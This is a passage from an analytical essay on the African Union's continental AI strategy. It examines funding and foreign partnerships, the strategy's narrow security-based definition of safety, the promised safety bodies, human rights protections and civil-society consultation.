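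A few governments spend their own money. Ethiopia allocated 1.13 billion birr (roughly $7.7 million) to its AI institute in July 2025, 42% more than the year before. Senegal has costed its plan at about $46 million for 2024–2028. Drawing on a March 2026 workshop with officials from twelve African countries, the OECD lists the obstacles for other governments as tight public finances, competing priorities, benefits that take years to arrive, and falling development aid. The fall in aid is a particular problem for the AU because its plan assumes that foreign partners will fill the funding gap.

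### Foreign money, chips and rules

The AU says AI development in Africa "should primarily rely on" investment by African governments and companies, so that the continent has capabilities of its own. In the same passage, it concedes that African private finance for AI is insignificant, and elsewhere it asks development partners to support datasets, computing and skills. These positions are compatible if foreign help is a step towards self-reliance. However, the chapter on investment sets no target for the African share and no date for reaching one, so it provides no way to judge whether reliance is falling.

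Nigeria's strategy, for example, had no explicit budget, and in 2024 two UN agencies together with Meta, Google and Microsoft provided $3.5 million for the initial rollout, according to Onunwa and Shehu. The sum is small, and there is no evidence that it changed the strategy's text, but the arrangement is uncomfortable for a government that may want to regulate those three companies.

Hardware is a harder problem. Africa had less than 1% of the world's data centres in 2024, and Munga and Quansah report a severe shortage of the graphics processors needed to train large models. In the most concrete investment to come out of the Kigali summit, Cassava Technologies, a company based in Africa, plans to spend up to $720 million on an "Africa AI Factory" with the American chip company Nvidia, serving Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. The project would reduce reliance on foreign cloud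 companies more than on foreign technology, because an African company would own capacity that customers now rent abroad, but the chips would still be American. The OECD notes that access to such hardware depends on a concentrated world market and on geopolitics.

Chinese companies are suppliers too. Huawei has a partnership with a Tunisian computing centre to build cloud infrastructure and works with Egypt on AI projects. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 pledged $1 billion for Kenya in 2024. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes China and the United States as rivals for influence that support African AI in different ways, with development agencies also investing heavily. Competition between suppliers can help a buyer negotiate, but these deals are with individual countries, so the AU has little say over their terms.

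Foreign influence also works through law. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, ECDPM, November 2026) traces how EU rules, competition between the US and China, and international AI safety summits affect African policy. The EU's AI and data protection laws can apply to companies outside Europe that serve people there, so an African company with European customers may have to follow them whatever the AU recommends. *The politics of locationality* (Obia, 2025) connects the two kinds of influence and argues that where AI is developed affects which countries can shape its norms. If so, the AU's hopes for a larger voice in global governance depend partly on infrastructure that it cannot afford.

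Sidney (2026) argues in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that African governments have in several respects moved earlier and more deliberately than many governments in the richer Global North, using data protection law, procurement standards and national strategies. He sees the real danger as "governance without power". His comparison is generous, given that most AU members have no AI strategy and few governments have funded the policies they wrote. But he is right to warn about power, because the AU lacks leverage over suppliers.

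Even so, there is a good case for foreign partnerships, because without them many countries would wait years for computing power and their researchers would probably keep leaving. Training the largest models is too expensive for most African states. The OECD argues that neither buying everything nor building everything is viable for most of them, and recommends combining local data, smaller models for particular purposes, and strong institutions. Nigeria has taken roughly this approach with a model for its three major languages, focusing on good data and useful applications. Masakhane, a network of African researchers with British support, has developed open benchmarks for more than 100 African languages. Foreign money paid for part of that work, but anyone in Africa can keep using the results if the money stops.

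This suggests that a partnership is better judged by what remains in the country if the partner leaves than by the funder's nationality. Trained staff, open datasets and locally owned servers remain, while rented computing and free trial licences do not. Among the limited options the OECD mentions, governments can also set conditions for market access or tax foreign AI companies' local revenue. A small country that tries this alone risks being ignored, but companies would find it harder to refuse terms shared by many countries. Negotiating those terms would cost the AU far less than building data centres.

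## How much weight do safety and human rights carry?

The AU cannot control the companies that supply much of Africa's AI, so its safety policy depends on what governments can test, ban and fix within their own countries. The strategy contains many more principles than procedures for doing this.

### Safety defined as security

The safety chapter fills less than two pages of a document of more than sixty. In it, the African Union defines AI systems as safe and secure when unauthorised and malicious people cannot get into them, data does not leak, and operators quickly find, fix and isolate any breach. A system that gives a patient the wrong diagnosis could still meet this definition.

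Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, define AI safety as preventing any unintended harm from AI, from technical failures to large social and economic effects. They define AI security more narrowly, as protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference and using AI for cyber-defence. In these terms, the AU's definition describes security and leaves out most of safety.

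The AU then turns to disinformation, hate speech, online violence against women, illegal surveillance, and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also discusses autonomous weapons and the danger that a military system wrongly predicts a conflict, so that one side goes on alert and the others respond in kind. The AU's scope is broader here than that of the EU AI Act, which excludes military uses. But the AU takes its main list of threats from a UK government paper that looked ahead only to 2025, the year the strategy's implementation began. The AU does ask for risks to be assessed continuously, which could make up for the short horizon if someone does it. Existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, is mentioned once, as a subject on which the AU Commission should lead Africa's part in global debates.

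The chapter covers malfunction in the least detail, although African users have already experienced it. Segun and colleagues point out that developers train leading models mostly on Western data. They cite a test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial facial analysis software misjudged the gender of 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of light-skinned men. They also report that Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020, and that the company failed to catch hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray war.

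The AU does address bias elsewhere in the strategy, and it suggests that health regulators may need to approve AI used as a medical device. But the narrow definition of safety still limits its practical plans. The AU wants a centre of excellence on safety to analyse risks to the digital sphere, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure, but does not list testing whether a model works reliably in Hausa or Amharic.

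### Three promised bodies

| Body | Its task in the strategy | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Analyse the risks listed above | Due by the end of 2026; Africa had no dedicated AI safety centre in August 2025 |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Train people, share experience, discuss solutions | No start date in the strategy; Segun and colleagues were calling for an annual AU forum in August 2025 |
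| Expert group on peace and security | Assess AI's impact and strengthen Africa's role in global talks | The AU has appointed an advisory group, which first met in March 2025 |

The expert group may exist more because of the Peace and Security Council than because of the strategy, since the Council had asked for one a month before ministers endorsed the strategy. Even earlier, in April 2024, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, the AU's director of conflict management, raised the lack of rules for lethal autonomous weapons at a West African workshop on the subject.

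In a September 2024 critique for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, G. Chege asked whether the AU's proposals were concrete enough to make anyone safer. The critique's title contrasts concrete proposals with "high-tech hype". Segun and colleagues cite Chege when they argue that the AU puts little emphasis on technical measures, such as systems to detect misinformation, even though it recognises disinformation as a risk.

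The strategy's text largely supports them. One of its fifteen action areas is to adopt technical standards for safety and security, but none of the five actions in the safety chapter is to write such a standard. Two would set up the expert group and the centre, one would launch the conference, and the other two would raise awareness and upgrade national cybersecurity.

The governance chapter has better ideas, which the critics undervalue. In it, the AU suggests paying people to find biases in AI systems and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. It also recommends public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, finds that the AU endorses transparency without working out how to achieve it. The registers only partly answer this criticism,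 because the AU names nobody to run them and sets no deadline.

The AU's recommendation on public procurement has less substance. The AU wants regulatory standards for the AI that governments buy, but it does not specify what a supplier would have to prove, who would check, or what would happen if the product failed. This is a serious omission because even a government with no AI law can refuse to sign a contract.

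Enwereazu also criticises the AU for offering no detailed counterterrorism measures or practical guidance on using AI in security operations. Terrorists and other violent extremists already use AI, and Segun and colleagues cite a monitoring group, Tech Against Terrorism, that archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content they had made. Enwereazu describes such groups' use of AI in Africa as still limited and experimental, but expects cheap tools to speed it up. Even so, a public development strategy is an odd place for operational guidance to armies and police, and the criticism would be stronger if aimed at the AU's security bodies.

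### What African countries were doing about safety

Segun and colleagues also used the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 19 subjects in 138 countries, to examine what individual countries had done. For each subject, researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions, and work by non-state groups such as universities and charities. They found evidence of at least one of these on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in 11 of the 41 African countries surveyed (26.8%, the paper's headline figure). Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this subject.

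The figure is of little use in judging the strategy, because the data covers November 2021 to November 2023 and the AU endorsed it in July 2024. The figure may also overstate what governments have done, because a country could count among the 11 through a non-state group's work alone. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds, and the standard for evidence was low. Part of Kenya's was a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI plan that would ensure safety.

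The paper proposes five remedies:

- AI policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to economic and social harm.
- An African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models.
- Public education about AI, through school curricula, free online courses and media campaigns.
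- An early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in more than 25 African languages.
- A yearly AU forum with a mandate of at least ten years, which would publish a report on safety, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The institute would fill the gap left by the AU's definition, since its first job is to test models. The forum would make the AU's planned conference more like a permanent institution. But the plan has no cost estimate, a weakness critics also find in the AU's own documents. The early warning system also needs more safeguards than the paper describes. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time and alert both authorities and journalists. A government could use the detection of "incendiary" content against its critics, and the paper itself warns that many African leaders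 have a poor record of tolerating opposition.

Seven of the paper's 25 authors, including Adams and Alayande, work at the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index and helped shape the AU strategy. So here too, the paper's criticism that technical measures are missing deserves more weight than its praise.

### Rights on paper

The AU says more about rights than about technical safety. One of its guiding principles commits Africa to AI that upholds dignity, gender equality and all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. Another rules out discrimination on many grounds, including pregnancy, economic status, disability, language and political opinion. The AU also asks governments to support women-led AI businesses, adapt child protection laws to AI, train police to enforce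 those laws, and assess a system's effects on women and vulnerable groups before and after it is introduced. For impact assessments in general, it recommends UNESCO's method, which can include consulting affected communities.

The AU would help states set up independent bodies that offer "redress and remedy" to people harmed by AI systems, but it leaves redress to each government. The strategy creates no continental body to hear complaints about AI, and it gives nobody a right to compensation or to an explanation of a decision, so a person whose government sets up no independent body has nothing to claim under it.

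For now, data protection law is the most useful safeguard. Akana and King'ori note that some African data protection laws restrict automated processing of personal data when it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Such a rule could cover an automated refusal of a benefit, for example. Regulators in Senegal and Morocco have taken administrative action against facial recognition, but Akana and King'ori found few other enforcement actions specific to AI. Data protection law also does little against a deepfake from an anonymous account, a chatbot's false medical advice or an autonomous weapon.

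Newer figures suggest that rules are spreading faster than enforcement. The 2026 edition of the Global Index covers 135 countries, and 79.5% of AI governance indicators in Africa have no legal framework behind them, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). TechCabal reports that countries in the Global South have increased the number of responsible AI topics in their national frameworks by 83% since the first edition, compared with 35% in developed economies. A low starting point inflates percentage growth, however, and most of the frameworks are not binding. African Wireless Comms (2026) adds that many countries in the index lack the institutions and enforcement tools to protect people's rights.

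### The African Charter and its commission

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights could be a stronger tool than the AU's AI strategy, which cites it, because the Charter binds the states that have ratified it, and nearly all AU members have. A government that used a discriminatory AI system could therefore breach the Charter even if it had ignored the strategy. But the Charter binds states more directly than companies, contains no explicit right to privacy, and normally requires people to try their national courts before they complain to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

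That commission, which is separate from the AU Commission that Faki chaired, took up AI earlier. Its Resolution 473 of 2021 called for a study of AI, robotics and human rights in Africa. CIPIT's *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy* lists the resolution among the strategy's foundations, alongside the Malabo Convention and the AU's data policy framework. Yet the strategy's acknowledgements credit only one contributor from the human rights commission and several from UNESCO. The AU's call for action assigns tasks to the AU Commission, governments, companies and donors, but none to the human rights commission. The AU thus missed an easy chance to connect its promises on AI with a body that already hears complaints.

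Such oversight matters in policing, which the AU lists among the public services that AI could improve. The strategy's summary names surveillance in general as a risk, but the safety chapter warns only of "illegal" surveillance, which excludes any surveillance that national law permits. CIPIT suggests that predictive analytics could help police allocate resources and prevent crime. But Segun and colleagues warn that predictive policing can worsen racial and economic profiling, and they advise against using it even with local data, because AI is poorly suited to predicting social behaviour. They also report activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, and in Uganda, where police said the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Given those fears, the AU needed to set conditions for police use of AI before recommending it.

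### Whom the AU consulted

CIPIT finds that the AU did not adequately consider the views of the users most vulnerable to AI's harms, although it acknowledges that experts from across the continent contributed. CIPIT wants marginalised groups, including people with disabilities and rural Africans, to have a way to report how implementation affects them.

On 22 July 2024, Pollicy, the Media Institute of Southern Africa and the researcher Kristophina Shilongo sent Faki and Abou-Zeid an open letter to Africa's heads of state, with close to 45 signatures. They asked for full participation at a summit where they expected leaders to adopt the strategy, a commitment to carry out the AU's data policy framework, and better ways of working with civil society. Ministers had endorsed the strategy four days earlier. Several signatories asked the letter's organisers for a copy of the adopted text.

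The organisers had received no reply when they later wrote about the letter, but this does not show that Faki ignored it or even saw it. The confusion about the timetable is better evidence of poor communication, since the organisers followed AU technology policy closely. They acknowledged that the 2021 consultation on the data policy framework had been almost as short, though the AU had at least shared a framework with the public. They believed that the AU's founding treaty, which lists popular participation among its objectives, required better.

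The strategy also drew considerable applause from people in policy, data science and development, according to Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad*. They welcomed its timing because it let Africa join the global discussion and plan for both benefits and harms, although other readers saw its speed as a fault.

### Is access more urgent?

The best defence of the AU's priorities is that being left out of AI is itself a harm. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* argues that Africa faces severe risks of exclusion from AI's design, development, deployment and governance. A farmer who cannot get advice in her own language is already missing out, while many of the dangers that foreign safety institutes study may seem remote to her. The AU's concern with languages, rural areas and people with disabilities is therefore part of its rights policy as well as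 its development policy.

Building capacity can also make AI safer, so the AU need not always choose between development and safety. Segun and colleagues point out that an unreliable electricity supply could shut down a diagnostic tool while it is in use, and that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African researchers to evaluate advanced models. Spending on electricity, data and servers would help with both problems.

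Surveillance is the exception, because better infrastructure helps a repressive government monitor people. Labour is also a hard case, because the wider use of AI that the AU encourages could eliminate some jobs in Kenya's and Ghana's outsourcing industries, which employ people to answer customers' questions and process data. The AU calls for research on AI's effects on work and for national policies to manage the change, but the workers will need protection before the research is complete.

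Poverty does not explain some of the gaps either. A safety institute with its own computing power would be expensive, but a public register of government AI systems, a standard procurement clause and a named office for complaints would cost far less, and the AU could have drafted models of all three for its members. The Africa Declaration of April 2025 was an opportunity to do some of this work, but Segun and colleagues found that it contained little on AI safety.
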